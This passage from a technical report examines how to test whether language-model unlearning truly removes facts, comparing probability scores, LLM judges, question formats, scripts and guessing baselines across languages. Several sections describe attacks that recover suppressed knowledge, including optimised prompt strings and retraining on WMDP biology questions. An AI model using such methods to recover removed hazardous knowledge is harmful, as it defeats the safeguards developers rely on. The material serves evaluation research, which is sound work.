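LingTea removed much more knowledge from Gemma than gradient ascent did when measured by probability, but Gemma still wrote correct answers to 147 of the 160 questions after either method. After LingTea, Qwen's probability was slightly higher than Gemma's, but Qwen answered only 25 questions correctly.

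The probability score averages over the whole sentence, so it doesn't show which token has become unlikely. Suppose the answer "Danielle Johnson's favorite animal is the bear" has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.95 and one with a probability of 0.001. The score is 0.48 whichever token is the unlikely one. If it is the first token, the model will open the sentence differently but may still write that the bear is her favorite animal, whereas if it is "bear", the model will name another animal.

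LingTea's result with Gemma probably has more to do with wording. Unlearning made the taught sentences less likely, but the model could still state most of the facts in other words or another language. Some correct values may also have become less likely but stayed more likely than any alternative. The pattern was similar in the held-out languages, where the probability fell from 55.82% to 25.92%, but correct answers fell only from 123 to 117.

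After unlearning, Qwen probably gave the values themselves a low probability. In the ten-token example, a model that had learned only the sentence pattern and gave "bear" a 1 in 20 chance, because the dataset has 20 animals, would still score about 0.7. So a score of 0.51 doesn't mean that half the knowledge remains. The written answers also suggest that little knowledge remains. Qwen got 25 of 160 right, while a model that picked every value at random from the dataset's lists would get about 16.

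General damage is a less likely explanation, because Qwen's score on TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering test, fell only from 17.50 to 17.26. The judge could have rejected correct answers in Greek, Macedonian or Thai, but it had accepted 159 of the 160 answers before unlearning. That shows it can recognise correct answers that closely follow the reference, but not that it can recognise reworded ones, which may be more common after unlearning.

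The written answers show that Gemma still has some of this knowledge, because a model can't give 147 correct answers by guessing. They are less conclusive for Qwen, which may still give the correct values more probability than a model that never saw them. To check, a tester would need to compare the probabilities that Qwen and the retain-only reference give to the value alone.

### What a judge needs in a new language

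*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends checking a judge's reliability separately in each language. For low-resource languages, it also recommends having humans evaluate at least a small subset and estimating confidence statistically.

A tester can check the judge on answers already known to be correct or wrong. Native speakers can write the correct ones, including rewordings, one-word replies, and replies in other scripts or another language. For the wrong ones, they can replace the fact with another of the same kind, such as "wolf" for "bear", and include some close alternatives, refusals and garbled text. The judge's rejection rate on the correct answers measures how often it misses a disclosure, and its acceptance rate on the wrong answers measures how often it reports one that didn't happen.

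These rates can differ enough between languages to change the result. Suppose a judge accepts 98% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones in English, but 70% and 5% in Hausa. If a model answers 40% of the questions correctly in both languages, the judge will report 40% in English and 31% in Hausa. A tester can correct for this:

true share correct = (share accepted − acceptance rate for wrong answers) / (acceptance rate for correct answers − acceptance rate for wrong answers)

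For Hausa, this gives (0.31 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.40. If the judge accepts correct and wrong answers at similar rates, the correction becomes unstable and the tester needs a different judge.

It also works only if the prepared answers are about as hard to judge as the model's real replies, which may be half-finished, mixed between languages or vague in ways nobody thought to include. Someone who reads the language well therefore needs to grade a random sample of real replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the two agree on 90% of 50 replies, the true agreement rate could be from about 79% to 96%. With 200 replies, the range narrows to about 85% to 93%. If there is time to grade more, the extra replies should be ones the judge rejected, because any disclosures it missed will be among them.

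## Multiple choice, free answers and reworded questions

A tester with good translations and a reliable judge still has to decide how to ask the question. An unlearned model may fail to name Carmen Montenegro's genre unaided but pick "historical fiction" from a list, or name it only when the question is reworded.

### What each format asks of the model

For a free answer, the model has to recall the fact and put it into words. In a sentence completion, or cloze test, the tester supplies most of a sentence, such as "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of", and the model finishes it. In multiple choice, the correct answer appears among several wrong ones, so the model only has to recognise it. A yes-no question gives the model one candidate to confirm or reject.

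In *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations*, Joshi, Saha and colleagues (2024) used TOFU's ordinary questions for both teaching and unlearning, then tested the models on the same facts in five new formats: multiple choice, sentence completion, analogies, odd-one-out questions and reading comprehension. GPT-3.5 wrote the wrong options, and the researchers checked the marked answers by hand.

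The table shows what Llama 2 answered after unlearning when they asked about Hina Ameen, a TOFU author who writes about geology.

| Fact | Free answer | Multiple choice | Sentence completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Karachi | right | right | wrong ("the historical city of Lah") |
| Studied in Karachi and Cambridge | the word "love" over and over | wrong | right ("the University of Cambridge") |
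| Titles of her books | the word "love" over and over | right ("All of the above") | wrong |
| Won an award in 2010 | wrong (1995) | wrong (2008) | wrong (1978) |

No format was always the easiest. Some right answers may also have been guesses, since "All of the above" is often correct in tests and Cambridge is an obvious answer to where someone earned a doctorate.

### One model, several verdicts

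The full results vary just as much. The next table shows Llama 2 after 24 steps of unlearning with gradient difference on ten authors (200 questions). The last column gives the share of the gap between the original and fine-tuned models that remained after unlearning.

| Format and score | Before learning TOFU | Fine-tuned | Unlearned | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer, word overlap | 0.403 | 0.926 | 0.402 | 0% |
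| Four options, accuracy | 59.0% | 65.0% | 59.5% | 8% |
| Two options, accuracy | 72.0% | 81.0% | 75.5% | 39% |
| Analogy, accuracy | 37.0% | 40.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Sentence completion, probability | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 82% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that unlearning works less well than the ordinary questions suggest. The apparent support from the sentence completions is doubtful, because the fine-tuned model gave the missing words a probability of only 0.018 even though it could write the same sentences almost word for word as free answers. The completion prompt replaces the missing words with a marker and asks for them after the sentence, a format that was probably too unfamiliar for the model to use what it knew.

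The multiple-choice results are also weak evidence. Learning TOFU raised the four-option score by only 12 questions out of 200, so a single question changes the share of that gain left after unlearning by 8 percentage points. The score of Phi-1.5, a smaller model, fell from 68% to 64.5% after it learned the facts, so there was no gain for unlearning to remove. Llama 2's odd-one-out scores stayed between 20.5% and 22.5% throughout, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

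The zero for free answers is misleading too, because unlearning made the model much worse at writing answers even about the authors it was supposed to remember. On questions about those authors, its word-overlap score fell from 0.94 to 0.42, while its four-option score fell only from 71% to 68%.

The reading comprehension test confirms this. Its prompt contains a passage that states the answer, so the model doesn't need to remember anything. After 30 steps of gradient difference, the word overlap of the model's free answers on the forget set fell from 0.57 to 0.17, but its four-option accuracy fell only from 71% to 67%. A tester who saw only the free answers to the ordinary questions could easily have mistaken this damage for forgetting.

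### Comparing letters or reading the reply

A multiple-choice test can itself give different results depending on how the tester determines the model's choice. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, distinguish several methods:

- The tester shows the options and compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The most likely letter counts as the answer.
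- The tester accepts the correct letter only if it is the most likely token in the whole vocabulary, so that the model would actually write it.
- The tester leaves the options out of the prompt and compares the probability of each option's text, averaged per token.
- The tester lets the model write an answer and checks whether it matches the correct text.

Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters always produces an answer, even when the model wouldn't write any of those letters. If a model gives a meaningless token a probability of 99%, B 0.04% and the other letters 0.01% each, the tester records B, although the model would write nonsense. Scoring the written reply can miss a correct answer. A program that looks only for a letter will mark a model wrong for writing "historical fiction" instead of "B".

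Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, found this problem in real models. They applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and tested the resulting models on the biology part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The NPO and RMU versions scored 28% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On one question, both preferred the same wrong letter, but when asked to write an answer, the NPO version repeated "@nate" and the RMU version wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone".

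The two methods lowered multiple-choice scores in different ways. NPO pushed the raw scores of all four answer letters close to zero and made them almost equal, while meaningless tokens scored far higher. RMU kept the letters' raw scores in roughly their original range but changed their order. A low multiple-choice score therefore doesn't show whether the model has lost the fact, because the model may have stopped following the format.

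Comparing letters can also make unlearning look less effective than it is in use. Some methods train the model to reply "I don't know", but the resulting models could often still pick the right letter. Their written answers varied much more, and one refusal method, DPO (direct preference optimisation), did best on them. A tester who compares only the four letters would miss the refusal that a chatbot user would see.

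In Fan and colleagues' written test, which they call "open" question answering, the prompt still shows the four options, after two examples of the expected format, such as "C. tiger". The test therefore measures whether the model writes out the right option, which is easier than recalling the answer unaided.

Feng and colleagues tried to recover removed biology knowledge by putting an automatically optimised string of tokens before each question. With that string, the unlearned model scored 53.9% when they compared answer letters, but only 26.3% when they checked its written answers. They recommend testing every unlearned model in several formats and reporting the results side by side.

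### Burying a fact under wrong answers

Unlearning can also make a model's free answers wrong by teaching it competing answers. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) call this obfuscation in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*. They tested it on five pairs of real people from Wikipedia, using Llama 3.1 8B. One method, WHP+, trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name inserted. After this training, the model said that Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian, had been Chancellor of Germany.

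The researchers compared WHP+ with their own method, DF-MCQ, which trains the model to give every option in a multiple-choice question the same probability. When the questions about the targets called for free answers, the DF-MCQ model refused 93% of them, compared with 9% for the WHP+ model.

Yes-no questions about true and false statements tested whether the models retained the facts after unlearning. The table shows how often each model answered yes, calculated from the published accuracies. The false statements in the third column use wrong answers that appeared in WHP+'s training passages.

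| Model | True statements | False, from WHP+ training | Other false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 30% | 48% |
| WHP+ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DF-MCQ | 78% | 58% | 66% |

The WHP+ model answered yes to every statement, true or false, so its answers don't show whether it retained the facts. Sun and colleagues present its yes answers to the true statements as a failure to remove the facts. The DF-MCQ model answered yes more often to true statements than to false ones. This could be a trace of the facts, but with only 23 true statements, it could also be luck.

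The multiple-choice test is more informative. Each question had five options: the correct answer, one wrong answer from WHP+'s training and three others. Random guessing would get 20% right. The table shows the number of correct answers for each pair of people, calculated from the published percentages.

| Pair | Questions | Original | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 64 | 28 | 11 |
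| 2 | 40 | 29 | 13 | 5 |
| 3 | 68 | 39 | 14 | 15 |
| 4 | 22 | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 39 | 19 | 28 | 10 |

WHP+ averaged 37%, but results varied widely between people. For the third and fourth pairs, the model did no better than guessing. For the fifth pair, it gave more correct answers than the original model, which had been confident on those questions even though it got half of them wrong. Obfuscation may therefore have weakened its wrong answers more than its right ones. A tester who reported only the average would miss two people whose facts were still easy to retrieve.

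DF-MCQ scored at chance level for nearly everyone, but it had been trained to give equal probabilities on this kind of question. Its high refusal rate is therefore stronger evidence of removal than its multiple-choice result, although Sun and colleagues also adjusted the training until the model refused. They tested only in English and leave other languages to future work.

### Whether the test supplies the answer

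Any test that helps the model may give it information it didn't have. Feng and colleagues raise this objection to further training and optimised prompts, two ways of recovering forgotten facts.

Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU authors and then asked it about other authors. Its accuracy on those other authors rose significantly, although it had never seen anything about them. The researchers attribute this to patterns across the whole dataset, but practice with the format could also explain some of the rise. Either way, a higher score after retraining doesn't prove that the model had the knowledge before.

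They begin their argument about prompts by calculating whether a prompt could store the answers itself. An earlier attack had used a string of 100 tokens to reach about 55% accuracy on roughly 1,300 four-option questions. Storing the answers to 55% of them would take about 1,430 bits, and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. This shows only that the answers would fit, but the attackers had optimised the string on fewer than ten questions, so the optimisation could hardly have stored the other answers in it.

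Feng and colleagues also overtrained a small Llama model on the biology questions and optimised a string for that model using seven of them. When they gave the original Llama the biology questions with this string in front, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried over some answers from the overtrained model, or it may just have helped the original follow the format. In either case, the higher score would not show that unlearning had failed.

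Does the objection also apply to ordinary multiple choice? The options contain the right answer but don't identify it, so with well-made options a model that never saw the fact should score about 25%. Llama 2 scored 59% on Joshi and colleagues' questions before it had learned anything about the authors. The most likely reason is that many of the questions give away their answers:

- One question asks for the name of an author born in Kuwait City, and the correct option is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.
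- Another asks what makes Hina Ameen's writing style unique. Only the correct option praises it, while the others call it simplistic, purely technical or focused on fiction.
- A third asks about Xin Lee Williams's early life and parents' jobs. Only the correct option names a different job for each parent.

A retain-only reference can also use these hints, so comparing it with the unlearned model removes most of their effect, as it does with translated questions that give away the answer. But if the reference gets 59% right, the test has little range for measuring the knowledge that remains in the unlearned model.

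If the unlearned model beats the reference on multiple-choice questions with well-made options, it has probably kept some trace of the fact. This matters for privacy, because someone who has narrowed a person's address down to four possibilities could use the model to find the right one. A higher score doesn't show that the model would reveal the address to someone without a list.

### Questions that take several steps

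A tester can also ask for the same answer through related facts. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, generate such questions automatically. Before unlearning, they ask the model about a person, such as Stephen King, and break its replies into simple facts, such as "Stephen King wrote *The Shining*". They then ask about the people and things in those facts to build a knowledge graph, a network of what the model knows. To keep it manageable, they add fewer new items at each step. With their settings, the graph averages 58 items after one step, 104 after two and 141 after three.

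The program uses the graph to generate three kinds of questions. A direct question asks who wrote *The Shining*. A multi-step question asks who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. An alias question uses another form of a name, such as "Stephen Edwin King". After unlearning, Shah and colleagues test the model only on questions it answered correctly before unlearning.

Researchers tested twelve unlearning methods and found that multi-step questions revealed facts that direct questions missed. They concluded from the models' internal activity that direct questions usually follow a dominant path that unlearning disrupts, while multi-step questions often follow other paths that survive.

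A correct multi-step answer is good evidence that the fact remains, but a wrong one is harder to interpret. The model may retain the fact that King wrote *The Shining* but have lost the link between the book and Jack Torrance. Questions chosen because the model originally answered them correctly will also include some lucky guesses, so its score could fall a little after any change to the model, even one that removed no facts.

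Shah and colleagues worked only in English, but their method could be useful in other languages because it starts from answers the model can already produce. A tester could build the graph from Hindi answers and use the Devanagari spelling of a name as an alias.

### Rewording the question

Smaller changes in wording also affect the result. Skow and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to reword the TOFU questions in up to 25 ways, taken from a linguistic classification of paraphrases, which produced 52,916 new questions. After unlearning, one model assigned the correct answer a probability of 0.827 when the question began "Tell me the full name of the author born in Baku", but 0.621 when it began "What is the full name" and put the birth date before the city.

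The table shows how often each type of rewording gave the correct answer a higher probability than another type did for the same original question. These win rates are for English, before and after unlearning with SimNPO, and are averaged over three model families.

| What changes in the question | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal verb (such as "can" or "might") | 77.7% | 67.6% | −10.1 |
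| Main and subordinate clauses | 54.5% | 58.8% | +4.3 |
| Question, command or statement | 53.7% | 58.1% | +4.4 |
| A word, for a common synonym | 52.1% | 47.4% | −4.7 |
| A word, for one that fits the context | 53.0% | 45.7% | −7.3 |
| Structure across clauses or sentences | 37.3% | 44.2% | +6.9 |
| One word for several, or the reverse | 45.3% | 43.4% | −1.9 |
| Active or passive voice | 38.8% | 43.0% | +4.2 |
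| Word order | 37.6% | 41.7% | +4.1 |

After unlearning, the correct answer was most accessible in questions with a changed modal verb, which ranked first in all three families. But these questions had an even larger lead before unlearning, so they were probably easier for the models to answer. Only 28 questions were reworded this way.

All five types of rewording whose win rates rose rearrange the sentence or change its form, while three of the four whose win rates fell replace words. This suggests that SimNPO suppresses the answer more strongly when a new question keeps the structure of the one used for unlearning. But the differences are small, and win rates only rank the types against one another, so they don't measure how much of the knowledge survived.

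Skow and colleagues translated seven types of rewording into 40 languages, but their ranking covers only English. The easiest wording may differ in other languages. For example, English uses a modal verb in "Can you tell me", where another language might use a verb ending or a polite particle.

### Native and romanised Hindi

Skow and colleagues tested the effect of script more thoroughly. They applied unlearning to some models with questions in Devanagari and to others with the same questions in romanised Hindi, then tested every model in both scripts. The answers were always in Devanagari. They did 16 runs across two model families and two unlearning methods, and measured the results on 318 facts about 20 authors.

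Testing both combinations separates the effect of a matching script from the effect of an easier one. Unlearning suppressed the answers much more when the test used the same script. If models simply found Devanagari easier, they would have done better in it whichever script the researchers had used for unlearning. On a logarithmic scale, the difference was 6.05 for SimNPO and 8.26 for RMU. If the logarithms are natural, a matching script made the answer about 420 times less likely than a different script did for SimNPO, and about 3,900 times less likely for RMU.

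The answer about Kalkidan Abera's genre, which survived in Devanagari after unlearning with romanised questions, was therefore one example of a wider effect. This effect supports Skow and colleagues' view that these methods suppress answers to particular ways of asking more than knowledge of the fact itself.

The logarithmic difference still doesn't measure how much knowledge remained. Part of it may exist because unlearning pushed the answer far below the level of a model that never saw the fact. All runs also stopped after 100 updates, so the effect might have spread further with more training. A tester would need the retain-only reference in both scripts to calculate residual access.

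### Translating the options

Multiple-choice questions are harder to translate reliably than free-answer questions, because a translation error in any option can change which one the model picks.

Grammar can rule out wrong options. Any animal could follow "Danielle Johnson's favorite animal is the" in English, but the Spanish version would end with *el* if the answer is a bear (*oso*), which rules out a giraffe (*jirafa*), a turtle (*tortuga*) and a whale (*ballena*) because those nouns are feminine. In Hindi, the word for "author" can have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues' options for the author from Kuwait City are Basil, Farah, Samir and Layla. If the translator uses *lekhak*, which usually means a male author, a model could rule out Farah and Layla and guess correctly half the time.

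Translation can also make the options uneven in length. A translator might turn "optometrist" into a phrase and leave "doctor" as one word. Comparing the total probability of each option then penalizes the longer one, while averaging per token may favor it, because the later tokens of a phrase are often easy to predict.

If three options are in Hindi and the fourth, "historical fiction", stays in English, a model may choose it because it is the only one in Latin letters. After unlearning in English, the model might instead avoid it because unlearning suppressed those exact words. One untranslated phrase could therefore make the same fact appear either retained or forgotten.

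Some models choose one answer letter more often than the others whatever the question, which can distort their scores, and this bias may vary by language. If a model always answers A, and A is correct for 16 of the 40 questions in a small forget set, it will score 40%. The tester can prevent this by asking each question four times, with the correct answer under a different letter each time. A model that always answers A will then score exactly 25%.

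Translating the option labels can also cause scoring errors. Russian lists are often labelled А, Б, В, Г. The third label looks exactly like the Latin letter B, which is second in an English list, so a program that merges lookalike letters would record the wrong option.

A model can understand a language well and still fail at multiple choice in it. Skow and colleagues tested their original models on Belebele, a four-option reading test available in many languages. Llama 3.2 3B scored 83.6% in English and 57.3% in Spanish, but only 22.9% in Portuguese, below the 25% expected from guessing. Yet after the model had learned the TOFU facts in other languages, Portuguese was one of the three languages in which it answered questions about them best. It clearly understood Portuguese questions, so the multiple-choice format or the scoring probably caused the low score.

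To a tester with no score from before unlearning, 22.9% would have looked like complete removal. Joshi, Sun, Fan, Feng, Shah and their colleagues compared formats or kinds of question only in English, while Skow and colleagues varied language, script and wording but did not use multiple choice to test forgotten facts. So none of these studies shows whether multiple choice finds more surviving knowledge than free answers in Hindi, or whether the difference is the same as in English.

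A tester could ask the fine-tuned model, the unlearned model and the retain-only reference about each fact in every format and both languages. The test should also include retained facts and some questions whose answers are in the prompt. If the unlearned model fails these additional questions in a given format and language, the tester should treat its failures on the forget set there as inconclusive.

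## Telling recall from guessing where the model is weak

A drop in correct answers is evidence of forgetting only if the model did better than guessing before unlearning. In a language it handles badly, it may not have done better than guessing, so neither a low score nor a small drop means much.

### Scores near the floor

After Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 the TOFU facts in English, unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score only from 10 to 6. Interpreting this drop requires knowing how a model that had never learned the facts would score in Turkish. If that baseline is 0, unlearning removed 40% of the knowledge. If it is 6, unlearning removed all of it, and if it is 10, there was nothing to remove.

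The study doesn't give that score. Its only figures for untaught models are in English and measure word overlap: 0.44 for Qwen2.5 and 0.37 for Gemma 2. The researchers used them to check for signs that the models had already trained on TOFU. They found none, since the figures were close to the 0.44 and 0.36 that Maini and colleagues had reported for two older models. A tester can't subtract these English word-overlap scores from a meaning-based score in Turkish.

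The retain-set results allow a rough estimate. The researchers taught separate copies of Qwen2.5 in each of the five languages and tested every copy in all five. The table gives the scores before unlearning for the 198 authors in the retain set.

| Taught in | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92 | 9 | 17 | 12 | 8 |
| Chinese | 8 | 92 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
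| German | 14 | 9 | 92 | 10 | 7 |
| Russian | 10 | 9 | 9 | 93 | 6 |
| Turkish | 11 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 93 |

The model scores 9 in Chinese no matter which other language it learned the facts in. If these points came from knowledge that had spread from that other language, the score would probably depend on which language that was. So a model that knew nothing about the authors would probably score about 9 in Chinese and, by the same reasoning, about 10 in Russian and 6 in Turkish. By this estimate, learning the facts in English added about 2 points in Russian and Turkish and none in Chinese. Knowledge clearly spread only between English and German, in both directions.

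Guesses can also disappear during unlearning. Xiang and colleagues mainly used DPO, which trains the model to prefer replies such as "I'm not sure" to the correct answer. A wrong guess sometimes gets a few points from the inference model that scores the replies, but a refusal gets almost none. A model that starts refusing Turkish questions will therefore lose points even if its earlier answers were only guesses. After unlearning in English, the German score on the forget set was 4, lower than any German score in the table.

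Results in the teaching language are much more informative because the scores there start high. The next table shows how far each score fell after unlearning in each of the five languages.

| Taught and tested in | Before | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
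| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning in English had a large effect on facts taught in German or Turkish, a small one on facts taught in Russian and none on facts taught in Chinese. Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning spreads best between languages that share a script and a family, and that English is the strongest source. The table mostly supports these conclusions, but some of the comparisons they highlight use scores near the floor. For example, unlearning in English lowered the English-taught model's Russian score from 15 by 9 points and its Chinese score from 14 by 4, and the margin of error on the Chinese fall was 5 points.

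Teaching the facts in all five languages avoids the floor. Qwen2.5 then scored at least 92 in each, and unlearning in English lowered the Chinese score from 100 to 92. This is clear evidence that the knowledge survived, whereas the similar fall of 4 points in the English-taught model is almost no evidence either way. However, this design tests whether directly taught knowledge survives, and provides little evidence about knowledge that has spread from one language to another.

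A stronger model can also help. Gemma 2, taught the facts only in English, scored 86 in German, 47 in Russian and 31 in Turkish, and unlearning in English reduced these to 13, 7 and 2. Its Chinese score was only 12, but rose to 32 after unlearning in German. Unlearning can't have taught it the answers, so it probably already stored some of them but failed to produce them. This was a single run with about 40 questions, but it suggests that a score near the floor doesn't prove the knowledge is absent either.

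### Guessing among options

The score that a model would get without knowing the facts is called the chance level. For a multiple-choice question with *k* equally attractive options, it is 1/*k*. If a model knows a share *s* of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*. Solving for *s* gives the correction for guessing:

share known = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

With four options, correcting for guessing turns an accuracy of 25% into 0% and 62.5% into 50%. The table shows the scores that Skow and colleagues report for their original models on Belebele, the four-option reading test, with corrected scores in brackets.

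| Language | Tiny Aya | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.4% (66%) | 91.4% (89%) | 83.6% (78%) |
| Hindi | 57.9% (44%) | 71.8% (62%) | 41.8% (22%) |
| Hausa | 50.1% (33%) | 28.1% (4%) | 30.1% (7%) |
| Yoruba | 39.9% (20%) | 30.4% (7%) | 26.3% (2%) |
| Somali | 30.3% (7%) | 29.9% (7%) | 25.2% (0%) |

Llama's Hindi accuracy is half its English accuracy, or less than a third once both are corrected for guessing. Belebele has 900 questions per language, so a model that guessed every answer would usually score between 22% and 28%. Llama's scores in Yoruba and Somali are both in that range. If this format were used to test for an unlearned fact in Somali, Llama would probably fail whether or not it knew the fact.

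But a low Belebele score doesn't rule out recall in other formats. After Skow and colleagues taught Llama the TOFU facts in six languages, including Hausa and Nepali, it gave fully correct written answers at least 72% of the time in each, even though its Belebele score in Nepali was only 32.4%. A model can apparently learn to answer taught questions in a language it reads badly, so a general language test can't replace testing the fine-tuned model on the facts.

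The correction also assumes that a model without the knowledge would be equally likely to pick any option. On Joshi and colleagues' four-option questions, Llama 2 scored 59% before it had learned anything about the authors and 65% afterwards. With 25% as the chance level, the estimated share of answers it had learned is 53%. Replacing 1/*k* with the measured 59% lowers the estimate to (65 − 59) / (100 − 59), or 15%.

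Corrected scores can be negative when a model does slightly worse than chance. A tester averaging these scores should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero would leave nothing to offset the lucky results and make the average too high.

### Guessing a free answer

A model can also get free-form answers right by chance, which is easier to overlook. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang and colleagues drew most details about their invented people from short lists. The table shows how often a model would guess correctly if it had learned the lists but nothing about the people.

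| Detail | Possible answers | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 50% |
| Religion | 3 | 33% |
| Education | 3 | 33% |
| Country of birth | 10 | 10% |
| Hobby | 16 | 6% |
| Job | 20 | 5% |
| Date of birth | about 22,000 | almost 0% |

A model that was only guessing would, on average, answer 1.4 of the seven questions about each person correctly, or 20%. Names wouldn't help it guess gender, because the researchers assigned the details at random.

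The smaller the forget set, the more chance can change the score, and this set probably had only 14 questions per language, covering two people.

After unlearning with gradient difference, the judge accepted 9 of Qwen2's 14 answers in Chinese and Korean, 6 in English and German, and 5 in Russian. The 95% confidence intervals are wide:

| Correct out of 14 | Score | 95% interval | Probability of doing at least this well by guessing |
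|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 16% to 61% | 10% |
| 6 | 43% | 21% to 67% | 2.4% |
| 9 | 64% | 39% to 84% | 0.003% |

Guessing can't plausibly explain the Chinese and Korean results. The Russian result, on its own, could be luck. The English and German results are unlikely to be luck, but anyone who tests many languages should expect a few such results by chance.

Scoring the details separately would make the test stronger without adding questions. Gender, religion and education account for about 85% of the correct guesses. The other four details give eight questions for two people, and a guessing model would get three or more of them right only about 0.6% of the time. Three correct answers to these eight questions would be better evidence of recall than six correct answers to the full set.

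These calculations assume that every answer on a list is equally common. That assumption failed in the pilot for *Knowledge Beyond Language*, where many of the invented people were Canadian. Hwang and colleagues call this problem "model-induced lexical skew". If 12 of the 20 people had been Canadian, a model that always answered "Canadian" would have scored 60%, even though there are about 200 nationalities. The researchers switched to a list of 88 nationalities, which lowers the chance level to about 1%.

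A model's guesses may also depend on the language of the question. Its guess about where an unknown person was born might be Russia when the question is in Russian and South Korea when it is in Korean. Both countries are on the list in the 2025 dataset. If the person had been born in Russia, the model could appear to have retained the fact in Russian and lost it in every other language. The chance level for the same fact can therefore differ between languages.

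### Measuring the chance level

Where a tester can't calculate the chance level from a list, three comparisons can measure it.

The retain-only reference can use the same clues as the unlearned model and make the same easy guesses. But it requires a second training run and may behave differently from the unlearned model in ways unrelated to the facts. For example, if unlearning has taught the model to refuse, the reference will guess more often.

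Without further training, a tester can also ask the unlearned model about new people, invented from the same lists, whom it has never learned about. This shows how the model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, including any habits it acquired during unlearning. The new people should have similar names, since a question about someone called Al-Kuwaiti is easier to guess than one about someone called Davis. If the model refuses questions about people in the forget set but guesses about the new people, it still distinguishes between the two groups, and someone could use that difference to find out whom the developer removed.

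The easiest comparison is to shuffle the answers, checking each reply against a different person's correct answer. If a model always answers "Canada" and 30% of the people are Canadian, it will score about 30% with both the correct and the shuffled answers. Shuffling also shows how often a lenient judge accepts wrong answers. It doesn't detect guesses based on clues in the names, because those clues point to the right person's answer. It works best when every person has the same set of questions. TOFU's questions vary from author to author, so the tester would have to match birthplaces with birthplaces and genres with genres. With only two people in the forget set, the substitute answers should come from the retain set.

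If the unlearned model beats the shuffled answers but not the retain-only reference, it is probably using clues in the questions. If it beats all three baselines, it has probably kept some of the knowledge.

### Requiring some knowledge before unlearning

A reliable chance level doesn't help if the fine-tuned model was barely above it. Skow and colleagues therefore include a language in their analyses of unlearning only if the fine-tuned model gives the correct answers an average probability of at least 0.10, and at least 0.05 higher than the retain-only reference gives them.

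The second condition prevents small differences from producing large values of residual access (R). Suppose the reference scores 0.10 and the fine-tuned model 0.14, a gap of 0.04. If the unlearned model scores 0.12, R is 50%, which looks like substantial survival. At 0.11, R is 25%, and at 0.09 it is −25%. Each change of 0.01 moves R by 25 percentage points. If the fine-tuned model had scored 0.60, the same change would have moved R by only 2 points.

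At a gap of 0.05, a change of 0.01 still moves R by 20 points, so results for languages that barely qualify are unreliable. If a tester averages over 50 facts and the answer probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average is about 0.03, more than half the minimum gap. Testing all three models on the same facts cancels some of this error, but probably not all.

Many languages fail to qualify. When Skow and colleagues measured the gap from the original model instead of the reference, about 65% of languages qualified for Tiny Aya and Qwen3, but only 30% for Llama, with the question and answer both in the tested language. Measured from the reference, between 36 and 117 of the 173 other languages qualified, depending on which language they had used for teaching. Leaving out the rest makes the remaining results easier to interpret, but it can also hide surviving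 knowledge:

- An average can conceal a few well-remembered facts. If a model had learned two of 50 addresses perfectly and none of the others, the average gap would be about 0.04, and the language would not count.
- The rule can exclude languages because of their scripts. If teaching doubles the probability of a whole answer from 25% to 50%, the per-token score rises by 0.21 for a two-token answer, but by only 0.04 for a 16-token answer.
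- A language can fail when the answer must be in that language but qualify when the answer can be in the language of teaching. All 173 languages qualified when only the question was translated.

The rule also makes models hard to compare. After gradient difference, no access remained above the reference in any qualifying language for 9 of 26 Llama models, compared with 3 of 44 Tiny Aya and Qwen3 models. Gradient difference may have worked better on Llama, but Llama also had fewer qualifying languages in which the researchers could detect access above the reference.

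Weak languages also affect correlations. Skow and colleagues found that a model usually lost the most access during unlearning in the languages where it had gained the most during teaching. With only the question translated, the typical rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. They point out that the gain and the loss both include the fine-tuned score, so some of this agreement is automatic. A model that gained only 0.06 in a language can lose only a little there, even if unlearning removes everything.

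A tester should therefore list the excluded languages as untested and publish their three scores without converting them to R. Reporting that these languages show no residual knowledge would treat the model's weakness in them as evidence of successful unlearning.

### Understanding the question but not producing the answer

A model can fail a Turkish question because it doesn't connect the question with what it learned, or because it can't put the answer into Turkish. To separate these explanations, researchers can let the model answer in the language it was taught in. Skow and colleagues did this for all their languages by scoring answers in either language. The table shows how much teaching raised the probability of the correct answer, compared with the original model.

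| Model | Question and answer in the language of teaching | Only the question translated | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
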